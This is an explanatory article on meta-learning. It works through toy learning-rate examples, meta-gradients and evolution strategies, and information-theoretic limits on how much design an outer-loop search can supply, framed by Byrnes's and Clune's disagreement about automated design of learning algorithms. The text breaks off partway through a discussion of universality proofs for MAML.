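# How much of the design of learning algorithms can meta-learning do?

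## What meta-learning is, and the dispute over its share of the design

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer searches for better ways to learn. An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts a program, usually a neural network, until the program does some task well. People write that algorithm and decide how large each adjustment should be, what the algorithm stores between adjustments and what counts as an error. In meta-learning, a second search makes some of those decisions by running the learning algorithm many times, scoring each run and changing the algorithm based on the scores. The idea is decades old, and few people doubt that such a search can pick good settings. Researchers disagree about how much more of the algorithm's design it can do, and in particular whether it could do most of it.

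### Two loops

Take a toy problem. A learner has one adjustable number, w, and its error is L(w) = ½aw². That is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0, and the constant a sets how steep the sides are. The learner can only measure the slope at its current position, g = aw. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, steps downhill in proportion to the slope:

w ← w − αg

The factor α is the learning rate. If w starts at 10 in a bowl with a = 1, the initial error is 50. With α = 0.1, ten steps reduce the error to about 6.1. With α = 1, the first step reaches the bottom. With α = 2.1, each step overshoots by more than the last, and after ten steps the error has grown to about 336.

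Those ten steps are an inner loop, meaning one run of a learning algorithm on one task. The outer loop searches over values of α by running the ten steps, recording the final error, changing α, and running the ten steps again. Any quantity that the outer loop sets is called a meta-parameter, and here α is the only one.

If the bowls vary, no single learning rate is perfect for all of them. A learning rate of 1 is perfect for a = 1, but for a = 3 each step sends w to the other side of the bottom, twice as far away. A learner that keeps its previous position and slope can instead divide the change in position by the change in slope, which gives exactly 1/a, and use that as its learning rate. This rule, called the secant method, reaches the bottom of any such bowl as soon as the learner has measured two slopes. An outer loop that can only set α will never find this rule, but one that can replace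 the whole update formula can find it, provided that the available ingredients include division and a memory of the last step. People choose an outer loop's search space, which is the set of all algorithms it can produce.

In symbols, write θ for the learner's parameters (just w in the toy problem, up to billions of weights in a neural network), φ for the meta-parameters and τ for a task. The inner loop pursues the objective

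minimise over θ: L(θ; τ)

by applying an update rule U, the part of the algorithm that turns new data into changed parameters, n times over:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, gₜ; φ)

where gₜ is the slope of L at θₜ. The run ends at some θₙ, which depends on φ because φ entered into every step. The outer loop pursues the objective

minimise over φ: J(φ) = average over tasks τ of M(θₙ(φ, τ); τ)

where M scores the finished learner, for example by its error on data that the inner loop did not use. To measure J even once, the computer has to run at least one inner loop, and much of the dispute turns on that cost.

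There are two common ways to improve φ. The first uses calculus. In the toy problem with a = 1, the error after ten steps is 50(1 − α)²⁰. Its derivative at α = 0.1 is about −135, so a slightly larger learning rate would have produced a smaller error. This derivative of inner-loop performance with respect to the meta-parameters is called a meta-gradient. Moving α against it with a step size of 0.001 raises α to about 0.235, and the next inner loop ends with an error of 0.24. For a neural network, there is no short formula for the final error, so the computer uses the chain rule to work backwards through every update. This requires every step to be differentiable, and the computer must either store the steps or recompute them.

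Evolution strategies don't use derivatives. They perturb the meta-parameters at random, run an inner loop with each variant and move φ towards the variants that scored better. If the perturbed learning rates are 0.08 and 0.12, the final errors are about 9.4 and 3.9, so α should go up. The two runs imply a slope of about −139, close to the exact value. Two runs are enough for one meta-parameter, but with thousands the estimate gets noisy and the search needs many more runs.

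Researchers call this whole phase meta-training. In meta-testing, they freeze φ and run the inner loop on tasks that the outer loop never used. Meta-generalization is how well the rule works on new tasks, with larger models or over longer training. It can be very poor, even in the toy problem. If meta-training uses only bowls with a = 1, the outer loop sets α = 1. In meta-testing on a bowl with a = 3, that α takes w from 10 to 10,240 in ten steps.

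### What an outer loop may change

The name "meta-learning" covers searches of very different ambition. From narrow to wide:

- An outer loop can set a few numbers, such as the learning rate, inside an algorithm that people wrote. The human-written code around the searched part is the scaffold, and here it is nearly everything.
- It can assemble a formula from a menu of operations, either for the update itself or for the error that the learner minimises. The product is a symbolic rule, which people can read.
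- It can train a small neural network that takes in slopes and recent history and puts out the change to each parameter. When such a network replaces a hand-written optimizer (Adam is the best known), it is a learned optimizer. Its rule is a black-box rule, stored as weights.
- It can train a recurrent network, one that carries its internal activity over from each input to the next, to be the learner itself. The outer loop fixes the weights, and whatever the network learns within a task it holds in its activity.

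Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, points out that a recurrent network is a universal computer, so in principle it can encode any learning algorithm. He reports a similar theoretical result for MAML, a much more conservative-looking method that keeps gradient descent and searches only for good starting weights. Even a modest search space may therefore contain every learning algorithm in theory. People disagree about whether a search can find the good ones with a feasible amount of computation.

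### The dispute

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argued against the idea that people might create artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks) by setting up a huge automated search that produces an intelligent algorithm, much as evolution produced the brain. Byrnes uses "outer" and "inner" more broadly than the notation above. He calls gradient descent an "outer" algorithm even when it trains a network to play Pac-Man, and he calls the trained player the "inner" algorithm. The two usages agree when the search finds an algorithm that itself learns.

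He thinks it unlikely that a search of that kind will also meet a criterion he calls "Outer As Lead Designer", which requires the outer algorithm to do the bulk of the real design work. Tuning the learning rate or the number of layers does not count, because a person wrote the algorithm and can still read it afterwards. A search meets the criterion only if it works out what the learning algorithm fundamentally is, and its programmers don't understand why the result learns at all. His example is a system that internally does reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) with tree search (trying out sequences of moves before picking one), without its builders knowing that it does either. The criterion therefore covers both who designed the algorithm and whether anyone can read the design.

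In a comment under the essay, he gives his main argument, which is that outer-loop meta-learning is slow, so people should not expect to get very many bits of information out of it. He concludes that it is a great way to find settings within a parameterized family of algorithms, but a poor way to do most of the design.

The essay gives the reasoning behind the first step. A learning algorithm that builds an understanding of the world from nothing can't be scored until it has run long enough to do so, which takes children years. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI algorithm would need at least weeks or months per run, and he would not be surprised if it needed more than a year. Programmers probably wouldn't wait through decades of such runs while an outer loop made one small edit after each. They would do ordinary engineering instead, looking at the results, forming hypotheses and running small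 tests. An outer loop that slow might collect only dozens of bits of information, far fewer than it takes to specify an inscrutable black box.

Byrnes also argues that automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated. For example, a computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, and the classifier has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms, by contrast, run for weeks on supercomputers and rest on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent. Byrnes added that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had ever heard of, but he wrote this before an outer loop produced DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule.

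Byrnes's last argument concerns running speed. A search over the weights of one type of network has to build everything out of that network's operations, mostly matrix multiplication. If the algorithm needs to sort a list, the search has to build sorting out of matrix multiplications, and Byrnes expects the result to run orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. One commenter doubted this, replying that designers can choose an architecture that suits the hardware, and that the overhead for any algorithm people care about should be well below tenfold. The same commenter agreed that meta-learning had made weak progress in the preceding years, but took this as evidence that a fully automated search would need more computation than hoped, perhaps 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, and not as evidence that it would never happen.

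Two years earlier, Clune had argued the opposite. He calls the usual approach to AI the manual path, in which researchers discover building blocks one at a time and someone must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working whole. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of this as possible automatically. It would search over network architectures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which learners train.

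His main evidence is the history of the field. In computer vision, people first programmed whole systems by hand. Then they designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 they let networks learn the features too, which worked better. Clune expects architectures and learning algorithms to move from hand-designed to learned in the same way. He notes that architecture search had already produced record results on standard image benchmarks, where it competed with designs that many researchers had refined. His examples for learning algorithms were smaller. One was ANML, a method from his own group that meta-learned how to avoid overwriting old skills with new ones and kept working over a sequence of 600 tasks. He also cites evolution as proof that a simple search can produce a general intelligence.

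Clune acknowledges that limits on computing and memory restrict how complex the tasks can be, how long they can last and how many outer-loop steps anyone can take. But training deep networks was also computationally demanding in 2010, and he expects computing power to keep growing. He expects the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term, but he thinks, with high uncertainty, that the automated path is more likely to reach general AI first. He expects the automated path to produce "a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand", which nearly matches Byrnes's criterion. So the two agree about what success would look like and that outer loops need a lot of computation. They disagree about whether that need is a temporary obstacle or a reason to leave the main design to people.

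Some of the disagreement may be about words. A commenter who liked the comparison with evolution expected outer loops to shape both the large-scale structure of future networks and how those networks update their own weights. Byrnes answered that the two of them might agree on what was plausible. He would still call an algorithm human-designed if a search had assigned a learning rate of 1.85 to one region of an artificial brain and 1.24 to another. Nobody might have a good explanation for those two numbers, but people would still understand the main points of how the algorithm works and why it learns.

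The sharpest exchange under the essay was about Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short text that both camps respect. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those that tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and vision followed a similar course. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Clune cites him in support of AI-generating algorithms, which would use whatever computing power became available.

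A critic in the comments said Byrnes had ignored this lesson, Clune's programme, and a series of published searches for optimizers and reinforcement learning methods. The critic saw hand-designing learning algorithms as one more case of people building in what a search should find. Byrnes replied that he saw no conflict with the lesson. He reads it as advice to write learning algorithms that pick up facts like "tires are black" or "the queen is a valuable chess piece" from data, instead of writing code for those facts. He said every success Sutton lists is a learning algorithm written by people. (Chess fits loosely, since by Sutton's account learning played little part in the 1997 program that beat Kasparov.) Byrnes then gave the example of the transformer, the human-designed network architecture behind today's language models, which *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. He thought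 very few researchers would call it a step in the wrong direction, like yet another handcrafted way to score chess positions.

Sutton's wording fits both readings. He wants researchers to "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", but he does not say whether people or a further search should write the meta-methods. He mentions convolution, which applies one small filter at every position in an image, as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use. Clune lists it among the building blocks that a search might discover.

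## How much information an outer loop can supply

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes infers that slow outer loops supply few bits of information, and this inference is partly arithmetic. Each bit halves the options, so picking one algorithm out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits.

### Counting what feedback can select

Suppose that an outer loop is deterministic, so the same results always lead to the same next move. It runs N inner loops, and each returns one of k possible outcomes. (If the outer loop only records "better" or "worse", k is 2.) The search always starts with the same inner loop, because no results have come in yet. The next inner loop can depend on one outcome, so there are at most k possibilities for it. After N outcomes, the search can have followed at most kᴺ different paths, and each path ends in one algorithm. Even if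 the search space is infinite, feedback can only choose among kᴺ end products:

bits selected by feedback ≤ log₂ kᴺ = N log₂ k

Randomness doesn't raise this limit. Drawing all the random numbers beforehand makes a random search deterministic. Different draws lead to different products, but the draws contain no information about which products are good.

The same reasoning limits the chance of success. If a blind search uses random guesses in place of the real outcomes, then with probability 1/kᴺ every guess matches what the real inner loop would have returned, and the blind search ends in the same algorithm as the real one. So if the blind search succeeds with probability q, the real search succeeds with probability at most q × kᴺ. An outer loop that gets 60 yes-or-no answers can be reliable only if the blind search would succeed at least about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

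Most searches get much less than N log₂ k bits. A score stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, but many of its digits may be noise, since two runs of the same learning algorithm rarely end with exactly the same error. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives at most ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits per measurement. If true performance varies as much between candidates as scores vary between runs of the same candidate, each score provides at most half a bit.

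A search can also use only a small part of the information in its scores. Suppose a learning algorithm has 1,000 on/off switches, and each switch changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others. An outer loop can find the best of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings in 1,001 runs by flipping the switches one at a time, which is about one bit per run. If the outer loop instead draws N candidates at random and keeps the best, the scores supply only log₂ N bits, enough to identify one of the N candidates. For 30,000 candidates, that is about 14.9 bits, although 30,000 scores of 16 bits each can hold up to 480,000 bits.

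Each additional bit from best-of-N sampling doubles the number of candidates needed. Byrnes estimates that a loss function found by one published search amounts to 104 bits, and selecting that many bits this way would take about 2 × 10³¹ candidates. Practical searches avoid this by modifying their best candidates instead of starting from scratch, which works only if good algorithms have neighbours that are nearly as good.

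### Inner loops that last for months

If each run of the inner loop takes a month and runs can't overlap, five years allow 60 runs. If each run is judged only "better" or "worse", the outer loop gets at most 60 bits. An inner loop of weeks or months therefore leaves what Byrnes calls "only dozens of bits". He contrasts this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training algorithm (the "outer" algorithm in his broader usage) used many gigabytes of information from the agent's steps to shape the agent.

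Some of the design work that he is willing to leave to a search would take more than sixty bits to specify. In the comments, he pictures an artificial neocortex with dozens to hundreds of regions, each with its own inputs, targets and settings. He guesses that specifying all this would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, but not millions. He lists automated architecture search as one possible source of those bits, along with the neuroanatomy literature, educated guesses by people, and a system that finds useful connections as it runs.

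The estimate of dozens assumes that the runs happen one after another. A laboratory with enough hardware for 1,000 simultaneous runs would complete 60,000 in the same five years, and computing power would then limit the search more than time. The commenter who suggested 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸ for a fully automated search was also treating computing power as the limit. Both figures are rough guesses, and they differ by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings of the available computation.

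How much information those doublings add depends on the search. Suppose one inner loop takes 10²⁴ operations. Then 10²⁸ operations are enough for 10,000 runs, and 10³³ are enough for a billion. With that 100,000-fold increase in computation, best-of-N sampling would go from 13 bits to only 30, while a search that gets one bit from every run would go from 10,000 bits to a billion. Running in parallel also makes it harder to stay near one bit per run, because an outer loop can't use the result of one run to plan another that starts at the same time. This loses no information in the example with the switches, but it loses a lot when each improvement depends on the previous one.

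Byrnes considers avoiding the long restarts by having programmers transfer what the learner already knows from one version of the algorithm to the next. He finds this perfectly plausible, but points out that people would then have to design the data structure that holds the knowledge, which settles a large part of how the system works. Some meta-gradient methods preserve knowledge on a small scale by changing the update rule during training without resetting the learner's weights.

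### A vector instead of a score

So far each inner loop has returned one number. A meta-gradient contains one number for every meta-parameter, a slope whose sign shows whether to raise or lower it. One pass forward through the inner loop and one pass back give all these slopes. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) gives the computation required as T(F + B), where T is the number of steps, and F and B are the computation for one step forward and one step back. The number of meta-parameters doesn't appear as a separate factor. An outer loop that measured 10,000 slopes by changing one meta-parameter at a time would need 10,001 runs of the inner loop.

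Sixty runs that each return 10,000 slopes, with eight meaningful bits per slope, can supply at most 4.8 million bits instead of 60. The outer loop can also split a lifetime, meaning one whole inner loop, into segments and update the meta-parameters after each one. With 100,000 training steps and segments of 100 steps, it gets 1,000 vectors of slopes per lifetime.

Much of this information is redundant, because gradients from neighbouring segments resemble each other. A gradient also describes only small changes around the current meta-parameters, so people have to set up a search space in which small changes lead to useful learning algorithms. Still, a slow inner loop doesn't by itself mean that the outer loop supplies few bits. Byrnes's conclusion also requires that the frequent signals be poor guides to the learner's long-run performance, and there is evidence that they are.

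### Where meta-gradients go wrong

Cutting a lifetime into segments saves memory as well as time. To differentiate through the whole inner loop, the computer unrolls it into a single chain of steps, and the memory needed to store that chain grows in proportion to its length. With truncated unrolls, the computer goes back only to the start of the current segment. The resulting gradient leaves out a meta-parameter's effects on later segments, so it is biased towards short-term gains.

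The bias appears in the toy learner from the first section if we add a second adjustable number, in a direction where the bowl is a hundred times shallower. Both numbers start out contributing equally to the error. If the outer loop scores learning rates after a single step, it picks about 1.01, which removes nearly all of the error in the steep direction (where a = 1). If it scores them after 100 steps, it picks about 1.96. At that rate, the number in the steep direction keeps overshooting the minimum for a long time, but the number in the shallow direction moves almost twice as fast, and the error after 100 steps is about a seventh of what it is with 1.01.

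A computer can avoid truncation without storing the chain by carrying forward a table, updated at each step, of the derivative of every weight with respect to every meta-parameter. For a learner with a million weights and 10,000 meta-parameters, that table has ten billion entries. Vicol and colleagues call the method intractable for large problems and note that most of the less demanding approximations are noisy, complicated to implement or restricted to certain models. Any method that updates the meta-parameters mid-lifetime also introduces an error, because the learner's present state came partly from older settings and the outer loop never measures the effect of the current settings alone. Small outer-loop steps reduce this error but slow the search.

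Longer unrolls reduce the truncation bias but can make the gradient explode. By the chain rule, the effect of an early step on the final error is a product with one factor per later step. If the factors are typically larger than one in magnitude, the product grows exponentially. In the original toy problem with a = 1, a learning rate of 2.1 multiplies w by −1.1 at each step. The derivative of the final error with respect to the learning rate is about 6,100 after ten steps and 1.7 trillion after 100.

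There the error blows up along with its derivative, so the problem is easier to notice than in a chaotic system. In a chaotic system, two nearby starting points separate exponentially fast but both stay within a normal range, so the error looks ordinary while its derivative explodes. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed this for a learned optimizer in *Gradients are Not All You Need*. They used it to train networks with 32 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, on a fixed batch of data so that training had no randomness. They then moved the optimizer's own weights along a line and plotted how well training went. The curve was smooth for short unrolls, but for longer ones it was smooth in some stretches and rose and fell sharply in others.

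Metz and colleagues also measured the variance of the meta-gradient when they perturbed the optimizer's weights slightly. At some settings the variance grew modestly with the length of the unroll, and at others exponentially. They chose the starting point and direction from ten candidates to make the instability visible, and many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves. But they also report that optimization tends to move towards the unstable regions. An outer loop could stay in the stable regions by using tiny learning rates, though people rarely want the optimizers found there.

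Recurrent networks face the same difficulty when they are the learner. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that, for all the popular types of recurrent network, the gradients of the loss diverge if the network's internal activity settles into a chaotic pattern.

Evolution strategies get around the explosion because they never differentiate through the steps. Metz and colleagues explain why with a one-line function,

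l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

which is a wide bowl with ripples on it. The ripples always have the same height, but they get steeper as w grows. At w = 1,000 their slope reaches about 32, while the slope of the bowl is at most 0.2 for any x between −10 and 10. The exact derivative is therefore correct and nearly useless for finding the bottom of the bowl. Evolution strategies compare heights at randomly shifted points, which amounts to following the slope of a blurred version of the function. The variance of that estimate stays constant as the ripples get steeper.

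The drawback is the noise that comes with many meta-parameters, and a short calculation gives its rate of growth. Take a pair of runs that shift the meta-parameters by ε and by −ε, where ε is random with variance σ² in each of P dimensions. If the loss is close to linear over that range and has gradient g, the pair gives the estimate

ĝ = ε(ε · g)/σ²

On average this estimate equals g, but its random error has an expected squared length of (P + 1)|g|². That is tolerable with one meta-parameter. With 10,000, an outer loop must average about 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 inner loops, to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. So evolution strategies, much like methods that use plain scores, need more runs as the number of meta-parameters grows.

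Evolution strategies also become biased when the outer loop applies them to truncated segments, for the same reason as before. Vicol and colleagues addressed this with persistent evolution strategies. In the ordinary truncated version, all the perturbed copies of the learner start each segment from the same state, and the outer loop multiplies each copy's error by its latest perturbation only. In the persistent version, each copy keeps its own state from one segment to the next and gets a fresh perturbation for each segment. The outer loop multiplies the copy's error by the sum of all its perturbations so far, because the earlier ones also helped produce its present state. The outer loop can still update after every segment, and the resulting estimate of the blurred loss's gradient has no truncation bias when the meta-parameters are held fixed.

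This takes more memory, because each copy has to store its own state and running sum. The variance of the sum also grows over time, since t independent perturbations added together have t times the variance of one, and that can add noise. As a partial remedy, Vicol and colleagues propose mixing in an ordinary gradient from the most recent segment. They used the method to tune learning rates, train a learned optimizer and train a controller for a simulated body.

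These results are from 2021, and the learned-optimizer example of Metz and colleagues used very small networks. But the trade-off comes from the mathematics of long chains, and larger networks don't remove it. Exact gradients are detailed and take little compute over short stretches of learning. Over long ones, the outer loop's gradient estimates are biased or have exploding variance, or it needs a large number of runs. Byrnes's argument is therefore weakest for features of a learning algorithm whose benefits appear within a few hundred steps, and stronger for those whose benefits appear only after weeks, such as whether a learner keeps building new concepts on top of old ones.

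### How many tasks the outer loop needs

An outer loop must also find meta-parameters that work on tasks it hasn't used. Several groups have applied information theory to this question and derived how the error depends on the number of tasks and on the number of samples in each. The simplest of these limits to state comes from Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*. For m tasks with s samples each, and in the notation of the first section,

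error ≤ H(φ)/(m × s) + H(θ | φ)/s

The error on the left is the average extra loss per prediction, compared with a predictor given the truth about every task from the start. H(φ) is the entropy of what the tasks have in common, or the number of bits a learner with no data would need to identify it. Every sample from every task provides information about this common part, so H(φ) is divided by the total number of samples, m × s. H(θ | φ) is what remains to be learned about a single task once the common part is known. Only that task's own samples help with this, so H(θ | φ) is divided by s alone.

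Suppose the common part takes a million bits and each task adds 50. With 10,000 tasks of 1,000 samples each, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.05 bits per prediction. With only one task, the first term is 1,000 bits per prediction, and the limit is too loose to be useful.

The first term bears on the dispute. A million bits about how to learn is far more than 10,000 yes-or-no scores could select, but well within what ten million samples can provide. Byrnes's argument arrives at the low count by condensing each lifetime into one score, so that limit doesn't apply to a learner that uses all the data. However, Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible hypothesis correctly at every step. No computer can do that over a rich space of learning algorithms. The formula limits how much data the ideal learner needs, but not how much computation a real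 search would need to approach its performance.

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2021), Jose and Simeone do not assume that the learner is ideal. They study the gap between the average loss on the meta-training tasks and the loss on a new task. If the outer loop trains on one part of each task's data and scores the result on another part, the average gap is at most √(2σ²I/m). Here m is again the number of tasks, and σ² reflects how widely the loss varies (it is 1/4 for losses between 0 and 1). I is the mutual information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), between the meta-parameters and the meta-training data. It measures how much information the outer loop has taken from its tasks.

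By this formula, the limit on the gap is lower when the outer loop absorbs fewer bits. An outer loop that picks the best of 30,000 fixed candidates absorbs at most 15 bits, so with 1,000 tasks the gap is at most 0.07. If it absorbs 1,500 bits from the same tasks, the limit rises to 0.72, which guarantees almost nothing for a loss between 0 and 1. To do a large share of the design, an outer loop therefore needs many tasks as well as many bits of feedback, unless there is some other reason to expect the algorithm it produces to work on new tasks. When an outer loop trains and scores on the same data, Jose and Simeone have to add a second term, which shrinks only as the number of samples per task grows.

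*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (Chen, Shui and Marchand, 2021) considers two extremes when training and scoring share the same data. If the number of tasks grows without limit but each task stays small, the uncertainty about what the tasks have in common disappears. Uncertainty about each new task remains, though it is smaller than it would be without meta-learning. If instead each task has a huge number of samples, the whole generalization gap vanishes, but the meta-parameters add little. Meta-learning therefore helps most when individual tasks have little data.

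All of these results assume that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drops that assumption and derives a guarantee with an extra term for the mismatch between the training tasks and the target tasks. More training tasks of the same kind don't shrink this term. Liu also finds that when training covers a broad range of tasks but the goal is to do well on a narrow subset, adding tasks only weakly related to the subset brings little benefit and can even loosen the guarantee. For anyone hoping to evolve a general learning algorithm on small tasks that need little compute and then use it on large tasks that need much more, the mismatch term is likely to be the main concern.

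### Bits received and structure computed

Byrnes also writes that it takes "an awful lot of bits" to build such an inscrutable black box. "Bits" here could mean the information that comes in from outside or the amount of structure in the finished product, and these can differ enormously.

A description much shorter than a trained network can be enough to determine it, as AlphaGo Zero shows. DeepMind built it in 2017, starting from random weights and the rules of Go, which fit on a page. It used no human games. By playing against itself, it became a very strong network with millions of weights that nobody can read as a list of Go principles. In principle, anyone with the code, the rules and the random numbers could repeat the computation and get the same network. Nearly all of its intricate structure came from that computation. The genome may be a similar case, since by Byrnes's figures it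 holds under a gigabyte and leads to a brain with over 100 trillion connections in the neocortex alone.

This is an inference from how self-play works, and it doesn't show that an outer loop could do the same for learning algorithms. AlphaGo Zero received plenty of feedback in the sense of the counting bound, because every finished game returned a win or a loss and a computer can play millions of them. The example does show that an opaque product needn't contain much information from outside. Byrnes can accept that and still object that an outer loop can't run enough trials when each inner loop takes months.

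Selecting just a few bits can produce a rule whose behaviour is hard to understand. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, one fixed table sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such tables, so eight bits are enough to specify one. One of them, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, and no general shortcut predicts what it will do. If an outer loop picked a learning rule this short, people could read all of it and still not know why it learns.

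The number of bits that an outer loop selects limits how rare its product can be, but sets no firm limit on how opaque the product will be. An outer loop with 60 yes-or-no answers will almost never find a learning algorithm that turns up once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random candidates. People can change those odds by choosing the candidates. Suppose that good learners turn up once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws from a space of raw programs, but once in 2⁴⁰ draws from a space that people have built from operations they already know to be useful. A search with 60 answers has a chance in the second space. If it succeeds there, the people who built the space have supplied 960 of the 1,000 bits, and the outer loop has supplied 40.

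## Tuning, selecting and inventing: what a search space allows

When people build a search space in which good learners are common, the outer loop may seem only to tune what they built. In the comments under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes took roughly this view of a search that had arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. He wrote that the researchers already knew the method was good and made sure their space contained it.

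Everything a search finds was already in its search space, so being in the space can't settle who designed the result. Every Python program was likewise a possible string of characters before anyone typed it, and nobody concludes that programmers only select. More useful questions are how rare good results are in the space and how much the people who built the space already knew about them.

### Four grades of contribution

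At the lowest grade, the outer loop sets values in a fixed formula, as when it picks α in w ← w − αg. We can test for this by deleting the numbers from the finished algorithm and checking whether we can still tell why it learns. We can for gradient descent, whatever α was, but not for a learned optimizer, because deleting its weights leaves only the description of a network that could compute almost anything. Saying that the outer loop only set some numbers is therefore true of a learned optimizer but not very informative.

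An outer loop can also select from a list of ingredients. In the toy problem, the list might contain plain gradient descent, momentum (which repeats part of the previous step) and the secant method. The search counts as selection if people could have described every algorithm it might produce beforehand, using names they already had for the parts. The number of possible algorithms doesn't matter. Twenty slots with ten options each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try, but each still combines known parts doing the jobs for which people listed them.

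Composing a new rule is a larger contribution. People fix the rule's interface, which is what information it receives, what it must return and when the program calls it. The outer loop then builds the rule from operations that aren't learning rules themselves. For example, it might build the secant method from subtraction, division and a stored slope. To count as this grade, the rest of the program should still run with any other rule that has the same inputs and outputs, and no single available operation should be able to do the rule's job.

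At the highest grade, the outer loop finds a principle that its designers had not provided for. Byrnes's imagined black box, which does reinforcement learning with tree search unknown to its builders, would qualify. Some researchers have looked for planning inside recurrent networks for the same reason. For a fair test, the designers have to list every mechanism they expect before the search begins, because almost any result can look intended in hindsight. Afterwards, someone looks for a mechanism that isn't on the list and disables it to see whether learning gets much worse, since a mechanism can be present without doing anything useful.

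Whether a result earns the highest grade depends on what the designers knew and intended, as well as on the result itself. Suppose they supply division and a stored slope, hoping to get some form of momentum, and the search returns the secant method. If they had never heard of that method, the search has found a principle they didn't provide for, even though mathematicians have used it for centuries. The same formula would count only as a composed rule if they had included division with the secant method in mind.

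How much a search invents is a separate question from whether people can read the result. A search could find an unforeseen principle that fits on one line, and a black-box rule with thousands of weights could turn out to do ordinary gradient descent. A search could therefore invent a lot and still fail Byrnes's "Outer As Lead Designer" criterion, which also requires an unreadable result.

### Dividing the credit

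The grades describe the kind of contribution, but not its size. A fair measure of size would compare the scaffold with the part the search found, by how long a description each needs and how much performance drops when each is replaced.

Byrnes compared the lengths for the search that arrived at temporal-difference learning. To run the search's best algorithm, he would first write "probably many thousands of lines" of code from human knowledge, including how the agent picks actions and the buffer that stores its past experience. Then he would add the loss function that the search found, which is at most 104 bits long. If the human-written code has 5,000 lines and each line compresses to 100 bits, it takes 500,000 bits, almost 5,000 times as many as the loss function.

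The raw length of a black-box rule exaggerates how much of the design came from the search. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits to write down. But if one random setting in a million performed equally well, the search would need to supply only about 20 bits. A better figure is the number of bits needed to pick out a rule that performs this well, though nobody knows how to measure that precisely for large networks.

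Measuring how much either part contributes to performance requires replacing it, because deleting it usually leaves a program that doesn't run. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, report an experiment of this kind, though on mathematical problems rather than learning algorithms. In code evolution, a language model writes and rewrites programs while an automatic check scores them. One of their problems was to lower a bound in a mathematical inequality from 0.3523. An elaborate pipeline called ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3521, and so did two much simpler methods, one of which samples many programs independently and keeps the best. The researchers then reformulated the problem by hand so that it was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget of $20 per method.

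The human change to the search space therefore improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as searching the old space had. Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of current systems "confined" because the systems don't change how the problem is formulated, even though a search over code can in theory reach any program. They also found that expert advice in the prompt can supply some of what a search would otherwise have to find. ShinkaEvolve matched an earlier result for packing 26 circles into a square in three out of three runs with such advice, and in one out of three without it. Three runs per prompt are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

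Even in this clean example, the credit can't be divided neatly between the reformulation and the search. The reformulation only provided a better space to search, and reaching 0.3482 still required searching it. When two contributions depend on each other, the losses from removing each one separately can add up to more than the whole gain.

The result also depends on the tasks. Suppose the toy problem has bowls with a = 1 and a = 3, a start at w = 10 and ten steps. A secant rule reaches the bottom, but it adds little, because the best single learning rate, about 0.49, also brings the average error below 0.0001. With a = 1 and a = 100, the secant rule makes a large difference, because the best single rate, about 0.016, leaves the shallow bowl with an error of 36 out of the original 50.

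A weakness of description length is that it depends on the programming language. A call to a library function, for example, is short only because someone else wrote the library. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can easily take more than 104 bits. The boundary between the scaffold and what the search found is also unclear. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, with a program stored in its weights. One part of the network writes the program into the context, and a fixed machine, also made of weights, decodes and runs it. If people supply the machine and a search finds the program, only the program counts as found, but if a search sets all the weights, the machine does too. The finished network could be identical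 in both cases, so working out the split requires knowing how the network was made.

The most serious weakness is that the accounting would undervalue people's contributions too. Suppose a researcher had thought of the same loss function and added it to existing code. The addition would have been at most 104 bits on top of thousands of lines, yet most of us would still say that the researcher had invented something. A lopsided ratio shows that a search depended heavily on its scaffold, but not that the search's contribution was minor.

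### What universality proofs leave out

Some search spaces look as if they should avoid these limits because they contain every learning algorithm. For recurrent networks, the argument is short. A learning algorithm takes training examples and a new input and returns a prediction, so it is a function, and a suitable network that reads all of this can approximate any such function. For MAML, the method that searches only for starting weights, the result is more surprising, because the training examples can influence the prediction only through a step of gradient descent:

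prediction = f(x*; θ − α∇L(θ))

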